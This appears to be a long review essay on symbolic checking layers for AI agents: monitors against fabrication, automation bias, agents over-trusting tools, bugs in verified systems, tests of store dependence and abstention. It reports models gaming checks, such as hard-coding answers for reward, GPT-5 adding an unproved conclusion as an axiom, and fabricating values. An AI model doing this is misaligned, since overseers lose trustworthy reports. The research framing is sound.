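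Kaynar's monitor reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. The rise in correct answers is important because any monitor can reduce wrong answers by withholding more answers. Honest failures also became less common, so the improvement did not come from abstaining more. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer correct answers with the monitor, although it also fabricated less. Gurram's much simpler monitor reduced wrong answers mostly by withholding more answers. It abstained on about a third of GPT-4o mini's tasks, and when Gurram rescored the runs against the correct tool results, those abstentions caught fewer wrong answers than random ones would have. Gurram has withdrawn an earlier claim that the monitor reduces hallucination in every model that calls tools.

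With truncated data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and in 224 of the 324 runs the monitor never acted because no error had appeared. Recalculating the total does not help when rows are missing, because the wrong total matches the rows the agent received. Telling agents never to invent values reduced fabrication overall to 13.7%, but it did not help with truncated data either.

When the researchers made the agents act without written reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Writing out its reasoning seems to help a model detect faulty data, though the text may be unreliable evidence of how the model reached its answer.

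### Does a right answer need an audit trail?

Objecting to `C = 10` may seem pointless if Louise really has 10 cakes left to bake. The most accurate Prolog setting solved more problems than any of the structured ones, and a company might reasonably prefer the extra correct answers. The argument for accepting such answers is strong when someone can check them directly. For example, anyone can see whether a proposed timetable has clashes without knowing how the model produced it.

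Most high-stakes decisions have no answer key. The most accurate setting got 38 of the 375 problems wrong, and when a program contains only a number, a reviewer can't tell whether it is right without solving the problem again or trusting the reasoning in words, which the Prolog program was supposed to make unnecessary. A structured program at least lets the reviewer compare each recorded fact with the question. The reviewer still has to do this, because the best structured setting got 46 problems wrong.

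Accuracy on past cases is also weak evidence of how an assistant will behave when the store changes. If a pharmacist adds a newly discovered interaction to the table, an assistant that depends on the table will block the next dangerous prescription, while one that answers from memory will continue as before, even if the two had identical records until then. The knowledge-graph experiments had a similar problem because most correct answers did not depend on the restored facts and so could not confirm them.

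### What carries over to frontier models

The percentages from the Prolog study do not carry over to today's leading models, because the study used one small model, one type of school problem and one training method. But the incentive to write only the answer does not depend on model size, because a reward that scores only the answer treats `C = 10` and a full program alike. It is unclear how strongly larger models would respond to this incentive. They would make fewer mistakes in full programs, so writing them should reduce accuracy less, but they could also solve more problems without the solver. Large models can make real use of a solver. In the tax experiments, o3 got many more cases right by writing programs than by answering directly. But capable models also take shortcuts. When GPT-5 failed to prove a conclusion, it added the conclusion as an axiom.

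Gurram's and Kaynar's experiments mostly used older or smaller models. The AgentAbstain results cover models closer to the frontier (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), although their developers have all since released newer ones. The strongest models in those results rarely invented a check but sometimes went ahead without one.

More capable models were not reliably better at stopping when they should. GPT-5.5 completed more of the legitimate tasks than GPT-5 (87% compared with 74%). But in the cases where it should have stopped, GPT-5.5 correctly declined only 61% to 64% of the time over three runs, compared with 70% for GPT-5 in a single run. Among Claude and Gemini models, the larger versions did better on these cases than the smaller ones. Liu and colleagues also found that a model's success on the legitimate half of a pair was almost unrelated to its success on the other half.

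## What does an approval do to those who rely on it?

People and programs that receive an approval from the symbolic layer can rely on it too much, which is the opposite problem from a model bypassing the layer. If they assume the approval covers more than it does and check less themselves, more wrong decisions can get through than if there were no layer.

### How a partial check becomes a full verdict

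Suppose Maria's pharmacy shows a green tick beside every prescription that passes the interaction query. The query checks only for drug interactions, but a busy pharmacist may take the tick as approval of the whole prescription and spend less time reviewing it. If the dose is too high for Maria's kidneys, the query won't detect it, and the pharmacist may miss it because they assume the software has checked the dose.

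This can happen even when the solver makes no mistake, as with the fake doctor's note. A reader who has stopped checking will also miss approvals that are wrong by the system's own rules. About 1 in 18 of Amazon's approvals were wrong in this way on its benchmark.

### When a layer makes things worse

Take 1,000 invented prescriptions, 50 of them wrong. Without any software, pharmacists catch 40% of the errors, or 20, and 30 reach patients.

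The pharmacy then adds a layer that covers 30% of the errors, or 15, and catches 90% of those, or 13.5 on average. That leaves 36.5 errors for the pharmacists. If the ticks reassure them so much that they catch only 5% of these, about 35 errors reach patients, more than with no layer. The table shows how the result changes with better coverage or steadier review.

| | Pharmacists catch 5% of the rest | Pharmacists catch 40% of the rest |
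|---|---|---|
| Layer covers 30% of errors | 34.7 remain | 21.9 remain |
| Layer covers 60% of errors | 21.9 remain | 13.8 remain |

In general, let E be the number of errors, c the share that the layer covers, d the share of those that it catches, and h′ the share of the remaining errors that people catch once they have the layer. Then

errors that remain = E × (1 − cd) × (1 − h′).

Adding the layer does harm when (1 − cd)(1 − h′) is greater than 1 − h, where h is the share of errors people catch without the layer, cd is the share the layer catches, and h′ is the share of the remaining errors that people catch. The pharmacists caught 40% of errors without the layer. With 30% coverage, adding it does harm if their catch rate falls below about 18%. With 60% coverage, it can't do harm, because the layer alone catches 54% of errors.

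The formula assumes that the errors the layer misses are no harder to spot than the ones it catches. They may be harder, because what is easy to formalize is often easy for a person to see. In the worst case, the 13.5 errors the layer catches are all among the 20 the pharmacists would have caught anyway, and 30 errors remain even if the pharmacists stay as careful as before.

Automated checking seems to favour the easy cases. In *One note in three* (2026), a panel of language models reviewed suspected errors in AI-written medical notes. The panel confirmed 32.2% of the suspected errors in doses and other measured values, but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. Some of the suspicions were presumably unfounded, so these figures are not detection rates. Still, anyone can check a dose against the transcript, while identifying an omission requires a judgement about what the note should have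 contained.

### Prescribers whose software gave no alert

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured how far people's checking falls, in a setting very close to Maria's pharmacy. In the study, 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribed medicines for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each case contained one medicine that was clearly dangerous for that patient. In a third of the cases the software gave a correct alert, in a third there was no alert software, and in a third the software missed the dangerous medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one.

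| Software | Students missed the dangerous medicine | Students left out a safe medicine the experiment tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Missed the error, false alarm elsewhere | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped students a great deal. When the software missed an error, students did much worse than with no software, even though they could check a standard drug reference on the same screens. The instructions had warned them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check, but nobody told them which kinds of error the software looked for.

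These figures suggest how much such software has to catch. If it alerts on a share c of the errors, and students behave as they did in the experiment, it reduces missed errors when

8.3c + 77.8(1 − c) < 49.1,

which means that c must be above about 41%. The students' catch rate fell from 50.9% without software to 22.2% when the software missed the error. If the pharmacists' 40% fell in the same proportion, it would drop to about 17%, and the layer with 30% coverage would leave about 30 errors, the same as no layer. The 5% in the invented example is therefore pessimistic, but a partial layer could plausibly bring no benefit.

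The experiment may exaggerate the effect. Whenever the software missed an error, it also raised a false alarm, so a student may have taken the alarm to be the problem and stopped looking. The participants were also students, and no real patient was at risk. On the other hand, Lyell and colleagues point out that people tend to rely more on more accurate automation. Improving a layer could therefore lead its users to catch fewer errors themselves.

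### Labels and citations on AI answers

Later studies of chatbots mostly measure users' belief rather than the errors they miss. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) interviewed eight users about confidence labels. One user took "very confident" to mean that the system had already verified the answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Others thought the label meant the chance that the answer was right, or how closely the answer followed its source.

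In the experiment that followed, 5,151 people each rated the accuracy of one answer about gardening, physics or medicine on a five-point scale. Answers labelled with high confidence averaged 3.77 and those labelled with low confidence averaged 3.62. The averages for correct and incorrect answers were the same, at 3.77 and 3.62 respectively. The label thus affected people's ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did, and both effects were small. The researchers did not measure whether anyone checked the answers less.

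Citations can reassure readers who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot anything they liked and attached either relevant or random links to some of the answers. People trusted answers with links more, even when the links were random, though random links raised trust less than relevant ones. They inspected the links for only 9.8% of the answers that had any. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that users of several chatbots hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time.

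Sources help some people catch errors. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with prepared chatbot answers. When the answer was wrong and had no explanation, adding links reduced the share of people who accepted it from 78.2% to 68.2%. But average confidence in the final answer rose from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, even though most of those answers were still wrong. More than half of the participants never clicked a link. Adding an explanation instead of links raised acceptance of wrong answers to 82.8%. A solver's derivation is more trustworthy than a chatbot's explanation, but it may have a similar effect on someone who only glances at it.

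An explicit "verified" label can also be wrong. The automatic checker in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) judged misleading claims correctly in 12 of 29 cases and marked most of the others as verified. The people in the study did only slightly better, at 15 of 29.

Some people keep checking after they see such a label. In *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026), a university course gave students study materials marked "AI-generated and academically verified", which a named tutor had checked in full. In interviews and feedback from 36 students, the label seemed to be a reason to use the materials, and students said they continued to scrutinise them. This evidence is weaker than the prescribing experiment because it relies on students' own accounts. The label was also accurate about how much had been checked.

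### Agents that pass on wrong results

Approvals often go to another program before they reach a person. Some models in the bypass experiments ignored what their tools returned. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite failure, trusting wrong results, by altering what three tools returned to 14 models. A web search returned a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. A "sub-agent", a second model that summarised documents, got one main claim wrong. A code executor returned numbers that were off by a factor of up to two, half of them with the sign reversed.

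| Tool | Wrong content in the final answer | Same, where the model was right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column is more worrying than the middle one. Tools exist to supply what a model doesn't know, so the middle column alone would not show a fault. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after seeing the altered search results. Stronger models had the same weakness. On a subset of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the wrong answer about half the time, and 33% to 40% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without the tool.

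How a result reaches a model can strongly affect whether the model adopts it. Six models adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers when the code executor returned them, but 1.8% when the same output appeared as information from the user. The set-ups also differed in other ways, such as whether the model could call a tool, so authority may not explain the whole gap. In web search, the source made little difference.

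Some models passed on a wrong result even though their reasoning mentioned a problem with it. In the runs where two Qwen reasoning models adopted a wrong number from the code executor, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% and 96% of the time and contained the correct value 73% and 64% of the time. Yet across all the models, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted wrong search results or numbers warned the user. Excluding Muse, the model that gave most of those warnings, the figure was 1.5%.

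### Can agents learn to doubt their tools?

Yang and colleagues tried three extra instructions on six models: to weigh the result against what the model already knew ("compare"), to investigate conflicts with further tool calls ("verify"), and to report conflicts ("disclose"). The table shows how often the models adopted wrong content.

| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
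| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Comparing worked best for search and the sub-agent, but it made models less likely to rely on good results. Their accuracy fell from 94.2% to 90.9% with correct search results and from 68.1% to 63.7% with correct summaries. Verifying barely reduced accuracy, so it was the better compromise, though it left most of the problem unsolved.

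Reliability labels on the search results helped only a little. Models adopted wrong answers 74.9% of the time when the results were labeled "High" and 70.3% when they were labeled "Low", although the prompt included an instruction to take the labels into account. Further training did no better. The most effective method on the search task trained models to prefer responses that resisted wrong results. It reduced the adoption of wrong answers by at most 4.7 percentage points, in a model that also lost 1.7 points of accuracy when the results were correct.

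The researchers could tell correct from altered code results almost perfectly using the internal activations of three models. Changing those activations made the models adopt fewer wrong numbers but didn't reliably make them give the right ones, and the strongest changes reduced accuracy even when the code results were correct. The models evidently had usable information about the error that did not affect their answers.

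Of the three tools, the code executor was the closest to a solver over a symbolic store, though it wasn't one. The results for it suggest that an agent would often relay a solver's wrong "no conflict" even if the agent had reason to doubt it.

### Where the bugs were in verified systems

Engineers who prove their software correct face the same problem, because a proof covers only part of a working system. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each prototype keeps copies of data on several computers and comes with machine-checked proofs that the copies stay consistent.

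| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
| The specification, which defines what to prove | 2 | A test in Chapar rechecked a condition that was already true, so it could never fail |
| The tools that run the proofs | 3 | A fault in IronFleet's tools could let incorrect programs pass |
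| The proved protocols | 0 | |

The last row is a real success. The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for faults in the protocols, which are hard to get right. Mature systems without proofs have many such faults. But users could still lose data in a crash, even with a sound protocol. Most of the bugs were in a few hundred lines of code at the edge of the proved part, where the proof's assumptions about the outside world were wrong. LeanGuard's adapter, which turns a shop's database into facts for the policy, is also at the edge of the proved part.

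The other specification bug, in IronFleet, shows how a proof can miss a feature that users depend on. IronFleet's server contained code to recognise duplicate requests and avoid carrying out the same one twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the server still passed verification because the specification didn't require it. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider the protection part of the guarantee. They then added a comment to the code clarifying that the specification doesn't cover it.

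### Does it help to state what was not checked?

That comment illustrates the best reply to the worry about false assurance, which is that a partial check is still useful if people know it is partial. In the invented example, the layer with 30% coverage cuts the remaining errors from 30 to about 22 if the pharmacists stay as careful as before. A screen could replace the green tick with "No listed interaction with drugs A and C. Dose, kidney function and allergies not checked." The pharmacist would then know where to look, and might catch more of the other errors by spending less time on interactions.

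There is good evidence that such statements can work for AI agents. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for a historical archive. When the assistant searched for documents from 1920, its search tool reported "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive held 4,772 and the tool had stopped at 20. Jeffries gave three models the same search results, with either wording like the original or wording that spelled out the limits. The table shows how often the models made claims that the evidence didn't support.

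| What the original wording left out | Original wording | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| The search had covered only part of a long text | 100% | 8% |
| The list was incomplete | 62% | 0% |
| A page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| A number identified a document, not a scanned page | 100% | 94% |

The wording also affected models that checked the answers. For the first three kinds of omission, Jeffries wrote 30 false answers and had three models judge each one. The models accepted the false answers in all 90 judgements with the original wording and rejected them in all 90 with the clearer version.

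A further test shows why checking against the store alone isn't enough. Jeffries took 46 false answers written by agents and asked models to judge either whether each answer was supported or whether it was correct.

| Question | Tool output only | With the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is it supported? | 96% accepted | 61% accepted |
| Is it correct? | 98% accepted | 0% accepted |

The judges needed both the missing facts and the broader question. A symbolic query corresponds to the top left cell, since it checks only whether the store supports a claim.

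The clearer wording sometimes contained instructions as well as facts, so the effect may not come from disclosure alone. It also failed almost completely in one case, where agents kept using document numbers as page numbers even when a tag identified them. Nearly every document number was also the valid number of an unrelated page. Using a different format for each kind of number, and having a program reject the wrong kind, would probably work better than a label.

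The evidence about people is less encouraging, though it mostly concerns vaguer warnings. Lyell's students missed most of the errors that the software failed to flag, even though they had been told to double-check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people received AI advice with a standing disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted, or with hints in place of a direct answer. Each measure reduced overreliance in some settings, but none generally made people better at telling when to rely on the advice. Participants in neither experiment were told which kinds of error nobody had checked for, which would give them something specific to do.

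Showing people the evidence may help them more than describing it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checking data that an AI system had extracted from documents were less likely to notice errors when they had a language model's explanation than when they had the source text or relevant passages from it. By analogy, a pharmacist may be better off seeing the list of drugs in the query than a fluent summary of the result, because a missing drug is easy to spot in a short list.

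A pharmacy could also measure the effect on its own staff. It could add test prescriptions containing errors the layer doesn't cover to the approved ones, measure the share its pharmacists catch, and stop all the test prescriptions before they reach a patient. In the invented example, the layer with 30% coverage is worth having only if pharmacists still catch more than about 18% of these errors.

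## How can one test and strengthen a model's dependence on the store?

A pharmacy can plant test prescriptions to check whether its staff still catch errors. It can test the assistant similarly, by altering an entry in a copy of the store and seeing whether the assistant's decision changes to match.

### Change one entry and rerun the case

Suppose the assistant blocked drug B for Maria, and the derivation rests on the entry that drugs A and B interact.

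1. Ask the model several times, without the store, whether the two drugs interact. This gives its answer from parametric memory.
2. In a copy of the store, delete the entry or replace it with its opposite.
3. Rerun the case several times with everything else unchanged.
4. Rerun the original case equally often, because a model's decisions also vary by chance.
5. Compare the two sets of decisions.

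Suppose this store also lists drug pairs that are safe together, and the assistant should refer a case to a pharmacist when the store has no entry. The model takes a second pair, drugs D and E, to be safe.

| Pair | Entry in the copy | Model's answer from memory | Decision if it follows the store | Decision if it follows memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Interaction (original) | Interaction | Block | Block |
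| A and B | Deleted | Interaction | Refer | Block |
| A and B | Safe | Interaction | Approve | Block |
| D and E | Safe (original) | Safe | Approve | Approve |
| D and E | Interaction | Safe | Block | Approve |

The two original entries reveal nothing, because the store and the model's memory agree. If they agree in 90 of 100 cases, an assistant that never uses the store will still match it 90% of the time. The useful measure is therefore

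dependence = (decisions that follow the altered store) / (altered cases where store and memory disagree).

*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with 542 factual questions and five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It recorded each model's own answer, then gave the model a tool result known to be right or wrong. When the tool was right and their own answer was wrong, the four instruction-tuned models followed the tool 86.0% to 93.1% of the time. When the tool was wrong and their own answer was right, they kept their answer only 6.5% to 17.1% of the time.

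Varlamov and colleagues treat the low second figure as a failure. But when people have checked the store that a gate uses, a low figure is mostly what the designer wants, because a model that can overrule the store doesn't have to follow it. A disagreement between the model and the store may still mean that an entry is wrong, so the assistant should report it to someone who can correct the store.

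Agents that have to find the evidence themselves may act without it. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, altered the evidence available to agents and found that the agents could retrieve relevant information and still act when the decisive piece was missing. Under their scoring, reading the amount of one charge does not justify refunding another, even if the amounts match. Therefore, a test should delete entries from the store as well as reverse them.

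### If the decision stays the same

An unchanged decision does not prove that the assistant ignored the entry. *DataTrace* (2026) tested agents that trace faults in data systems. Whenever an agent reached an important record, the software replaced the record with a notice that access was restricted. The agents' diagnoses changed only modestly, and without repeated runs that left the records in place, nobody could tell how much of that change was due to chance. The change may have been small because other records held the same information, so a tester should remove every copy of a fact, along with any other facts that imply it.

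Keeping the run identical up to the point of the change also helps. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this by deleting one document from a search result and replaying the logged run from that step. Even then, a test may not settle whether an action depends on a record. In that case, the system in *StateWise* (2026) still checks that the record is valid if it is closely linked to a consequential action.

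Complete dependence on the store is easy to recognise, because removing a value makes the model fail every task that needs it. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) reports this result for a coding agent that needed eight values, each stored in one file and each supporting four tests of the finished program. The tests also contained the values, so they were hidden from the agent. With 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 values removed, the typical program passed 32, 24, 16, 8 and 0 tests. It lost exactly four tests for each missing value, so the agent's memory made up for none of the loss.

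### Why accuracy is not enough

Adding a store can make a system more accurate even if the system doesn't depend on the store's contents. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) trained two small models to answer science questions using a knowledge graph. The models scored 66.8% and 68.0%, compared with 62.0% for a model without a graph. The researchers then deleted all but ten of the graph's links and retested the same models, which scored 66.8% and 67.6%.

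On a second set of questions, the same deletion removed the whole gain. Accuracy with the complete graph did not reveal this difference. El Khatib and Difallah ran the questions without any store, which shows how many the model can answer from memory. To test whether a given answer depends on the store, one has to alter the store.

Overall accuracy can even favour a system that bypasses the store. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests, the store covers 800. Two assistants handle those equally well, but the first refers the remaining 200 to a person, while the second answers them from memory.

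| | Covered: right | Covered: wrong | Uncovered: right | Uncovered: wrong | Referred | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refers uncovered requests | 760 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 76% |
| Answers them from memory | 760 | 40 | 120 | 80 | 0 | 88% |

The second assistant looks better by 12 points but makes three times as many errors. A fair report would give accuracy and dependence for the covered requests, and the share of uncovered requests that the assistant refers.

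### Which entries to delete

The effect of a deletion depends greatly on which facts are deleted. *MissDiag* measures this by running each question twice, once with all the supporting facts and once with some missing. It removes up to 30% of the links in four ways: at random, around the subject of the question, by relation (starting with the most common), and around the answer. It tests 13 systems on 1,050 questions. The table gives F1 scores for four of these systems and the points lost under each kind of deletion. A negative number is a gain.

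| System | Complete | Random | Around the subject | By relation | Around the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSM (trained on such graphs) | 46.7 | 3.0 | −24.1 | −5.2 | 12.1 |
| Generate-on-Graph | 81.7 | 12.1 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, facts in the prompt | 85.3 | 11.1 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, facts in the prompt | 90.0 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 17.0 |

Removing links around the answer hurt all 13 systems the most, lowering their scores by 10.3 to 21.3 points. Removing links around the subject often did little harm and sometimes helped, probably because it left fewer distracting facts. The comparison is not quite even because some questions had too few links of that kind to reach the 30%.

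The pattern held when the researchers removed 10% or 50% of the links, and when they accepted differently worded answers with the same meaning. For the language models that read the facts in the prompt, deletions around the answer lowered scores by 26.7 points on small sets of facts and by 7.4 on large ones, presumably because the large sets offered other ways to reach the answer. Random deletion would therefore make a system look less dependent on its store than it is, so a dependence test should target the entries in the derivation.

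*MissDiag*'s scores also need care because the expected answer stays the same after a deletion. A system that correctly returns "unknown" therefore loses as many points as one that guesses wrong, while one that has memorized the answer loses none. Scoring for a safety gate would have to reward correct abstention.

### How much does the store cover?

Reporting covered and uncovered cases separately requires knowing which cases the store covers. Three measures help, and each misses something.

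| Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Share of real requests that the store's vocabulary can express | Details that the translation drops, such as a doctor's note being fake; missing facts and rules |
| Share of queries that end in "unknown" | Missing exceptions and outdated entries, which still give a valid derivation |
| Share of decided cases in which experts find a gap | Rare gaps, and anything the experts also overlook |

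Under the closed-world assumption, the share of unknowns is always zero, so it is meaningless. Under the open-world assumption, it can be too high if the system counts timeouts and badly written queries as gaps in the store.

The measures work best together. Suppose a pharmacy receives 1,000 requests and its store's vocabulary can express 940 of them. Of these, 70 end in "unknown" and 870 in a decision. Experts review 300 of the decisions and find that 12, or 4%, needed information the store lacks, such as kidney function. That suggests about 35 of the 870 decisions have such a gap, though with a sample this size the true number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 20 to 60. The store then covers about 835 of the 1,000 requests, rather than the 870 the pharmacy would have estimated without the expert review.

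The sample has to come from real requests, because a store can cover its source documents almost completely and still lack much of what its users need. In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used small models to extract facts from documents into a store. Claude Opus 5 checked the extraction on 25 Wikipedia articles and found that it had missed only 19 of 723 facts. But a store built from Wikipedia alone was much less useful for predicting general web text than one that also included web pages.

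### Enforcing and rewarding the use of the store

The most reliable way to strengthen dependence is to enforce it outside the model, as LeanGuard does by blocking any call that its policy does not allow. The action then has to follow the solver's result. But the model may still influence the query. If it leaves drug A out of Maria's record, changing the entry for drugs A and B will have no effect.

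Forcing a model to run a query is a weaker way to make it depend on the store. Feldman and colleagues forced their model to run a lookup before answering each of 1,399 questions about obscure people and works. This corrected 101 answers but made 63 correct ones wrong. When no entry matched closely enough, the software dropped the lookup and let the model answer from memory, whereas a gate would have to abstain.

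Training can also reward real use of the query. The structure rewards in the Prolog study did so only in part, because some of the facts in the programs may have had no effect on the answer. Changing a fact would show whether it has an effect. If Louise needs 120 cakes instead of 60, a program that calculates the remainder returns 20 instead of 10, while one that hard-codes `C = 10` still returns 10. Training could include this check automatically and reward only the programs that pass.

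Such training needs a separate check on abstention. Varlamov and colleagues tried three prompts and two kinds of training to make four models better at choosing between memory and a tool. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and method, the models became less likely to abstain after a tool error or on an unanswerable question. In the worst case, training made Mistral-7B keep its correct answers far more often but cut its rate of abstention after tool errors from 73.9% to 16.2%.

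### Keeping facts out of the model's weights

A model cannot answer from memory if it never memorised the facts. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained small models that look facts up in an external database. (The team now calls them "limited memory" language models.)

GPT-4o first marked the facts in a small set of passages. A smaller model learned from these examples and then marked the rest of a Wikipedia collection of about 3 billion tokens (words and parts of words), which produced a database of 54.6 million facts. In the marked text, the words "Napoleon was born on" are followed by a lookup of Napoleon's birth date, the database's reply "August 15, 1769", and then the same date as part of the sentence.

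A language model normally trains by predicting every token from the ones before it. Here the training loss, the quantity that training reduces, leaves out the database's replies. If V is the set of positions they occupy, the loss is

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over every position t not in V.

Training therefore does not reward the model for predicting Napoleon's birth date before the lookup. The model learns to write the lookup and copy the reply into the sentence.

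Feldman and colleagues developed the method further. In the table, both teams compare their model with an ordinary one of the same size, then switch the store off. Zhao's model has 382 million parameters and Feldman's has 360 million.

| Model and test | Ordinary model | With the store | Store switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao: statements in biographies that a reference source supports | 14.0% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
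| Zhao: sentences completed with the right fact | 52.0% | 58.1% | 38.5% |
| Feldman: questions about obscure people and works | 18.9% | 50.6% | 17.3% |
| Feldman: difficult factual questions | 1.3% | 21.7% | 0.5% |

The large drops are good evidence that the models depend on their stores, though some of the loss may come from running the models in a way they weren't trained for. The 38.5% shows that the separation is incomplete. Some of those sentences are easy to guess, but Zhao and colleagues accept that some facts remain in the weights.

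They also tested deletion on invented biographies of 200 authors. After they removed the database entries for 5% of the material, a statistical test could not distinguish the model from one that had never trained on that material, and its other abilities did not suffer.

The model can still ignore what the database returns. While writing a biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, it looked up the year he joined a club. The database returned the club's name, "Kawasaki Frontale", but the model wrote "2013", a year that no lookup had returned.

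The method has substantial drawbacks. Someone has to mark facts throughout the training text, and each lookup adds text that the model must process. The database holds simple facts about named things, so it could store the fact that two drugs interact but not a rule with exceptions. It also returns the closest match to a lookup, which may be the wrong entry. Training took little compute, at most eight days on one H100 chip for the Llama-style models, but only because the models were tiny. Neither team has shown that the method works at the size of today's leading models.

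Feldman's version also lacks a readable query, because the model searches with a list of numbers taken from its internal state. An auditor can read what the search returned but not what the model searched for. A version that wrote its queries in English scored 43.2% on the questions about obscure people and works, compared with 50.6% for Feldman's version, and took 28.6 milliseconds to form each query, compared with 2.2.

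The more a model depends on the store, the more the quality of its queries matters. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 answers and found 45 errors. In 32 the lookup returned the wrong information, in 12 the model never looked up the fact it needed, and in only one it misused a correct result. When asked who wrote *Rage*, a title that at least five books share, the model relied on the store as intended and gave the result it found, Bob Woodward, but the expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman.

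### When should the system abstain?

Whether to refer a case depends on how often each option is wrong and what an error costs. Let p be the chance that the automatic decision is wrong, h the chance that a person's decision is wrong, W the cost of a wrong decision and R the cost of a referral. The system should decide by itself only if

pW < R + hW, or equivalently p < R/W + h.

Suppose a pharmacist's review costs $10, a wrong approval costs $2,000 on average, and pharmacists wrongly approve 0.2% of the cases they review. A referral then has an expected cost of $14, so the assistant should approve cases itself only if fewer than 10/2,000 + 0.002 = 0.7% of those approvals would be wrong. If approvals based on an explicit "safe" entry are wrong 0.3% of the time, each has an expected cost of $6, and the assistant should approve those cases. If approvals without an entry are wrong 3% of the time,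 each has an expected cost of $60, and the assistant should refer those cases.

Experts have to estimate the error rate from reviewed cases, and a low limit requires many cases. If they find no errors in 300 approvals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% at the 95% confidence level, which is above the limit. They would need to review about 430 approvals without finding an error to show that the rate is within the limit.

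An average cost can also hide the worst outcomes. The tax study's formula assigned each error its own cost, and a pharmacy could similarly set separate limits for mild and dangerous interactions. For an error that could kill, W is so large that R/W is close to zero, so the system should decide alone only if it is wrong less often than the pharmacist.

### Checks that cannot change the decision

A system can also check too much, since a query is worth running only if some possible result would change the decision. *Redundant Checks Before Action* (Yin, 2026) describes an agent that ran checks that could not change its decision. The agent had to open a simulated door. A register listed which key worked, and the instructions explained that inspecting a key would only repeat what was in the register. The agent still inspected the key first in 14 of 48 sessions, but in none of 48 when the conversation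 began with the remark "Penguins are birds" and the reply "Understood". It opened every door in both conditions, and each matched pair of sessions used the same key.

In another experiment, the agent inspected a key first in 9 of 12 sessions when the menu listed the inspection tool first, and in 1 of 12 when it listed the opening tool first. These results show that the number of queries in a log is a poor measure of dependence, because an agent may run a query for reasons unrelated to the decision. They come from one model in an artificial task with an optional check, so they don't show that small talk makes agents skip required checks.

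Needless checks can also cause failures. In another experiment, with two keys that both worked, the agent asked to inspect both at once in 12 of 48 sessions. The software allowed only one call at a time, so it ended those sessions before the agent could open the door.

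## Can the approach work where the rules cannot all be written down?

A refund policy fits on a few pages, and a tax code is long but finite. Whether drug B is safe for Maria is a more open question, because nobody has a complete list of the ways a drug can harm a patient. Some researchers still want formal checks to govern decisions about safety in general, including what powerful AI systems may do. Their critics doubt that anyone can put enough facts about the world, or an agreed definition of "harm", into a store.

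### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically what would happen if an AI system took a given action. A specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the chance that it fails. The pharmacy's gate is a small version of this design, with the interaction table as its world model and "no conflict" as its specification. But Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification.

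Their case starts from the limits of testing. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. They also expect AI to do most of the hard work of finding proofs. People would not have to trust the AI, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check even a proof that was very hard to find.

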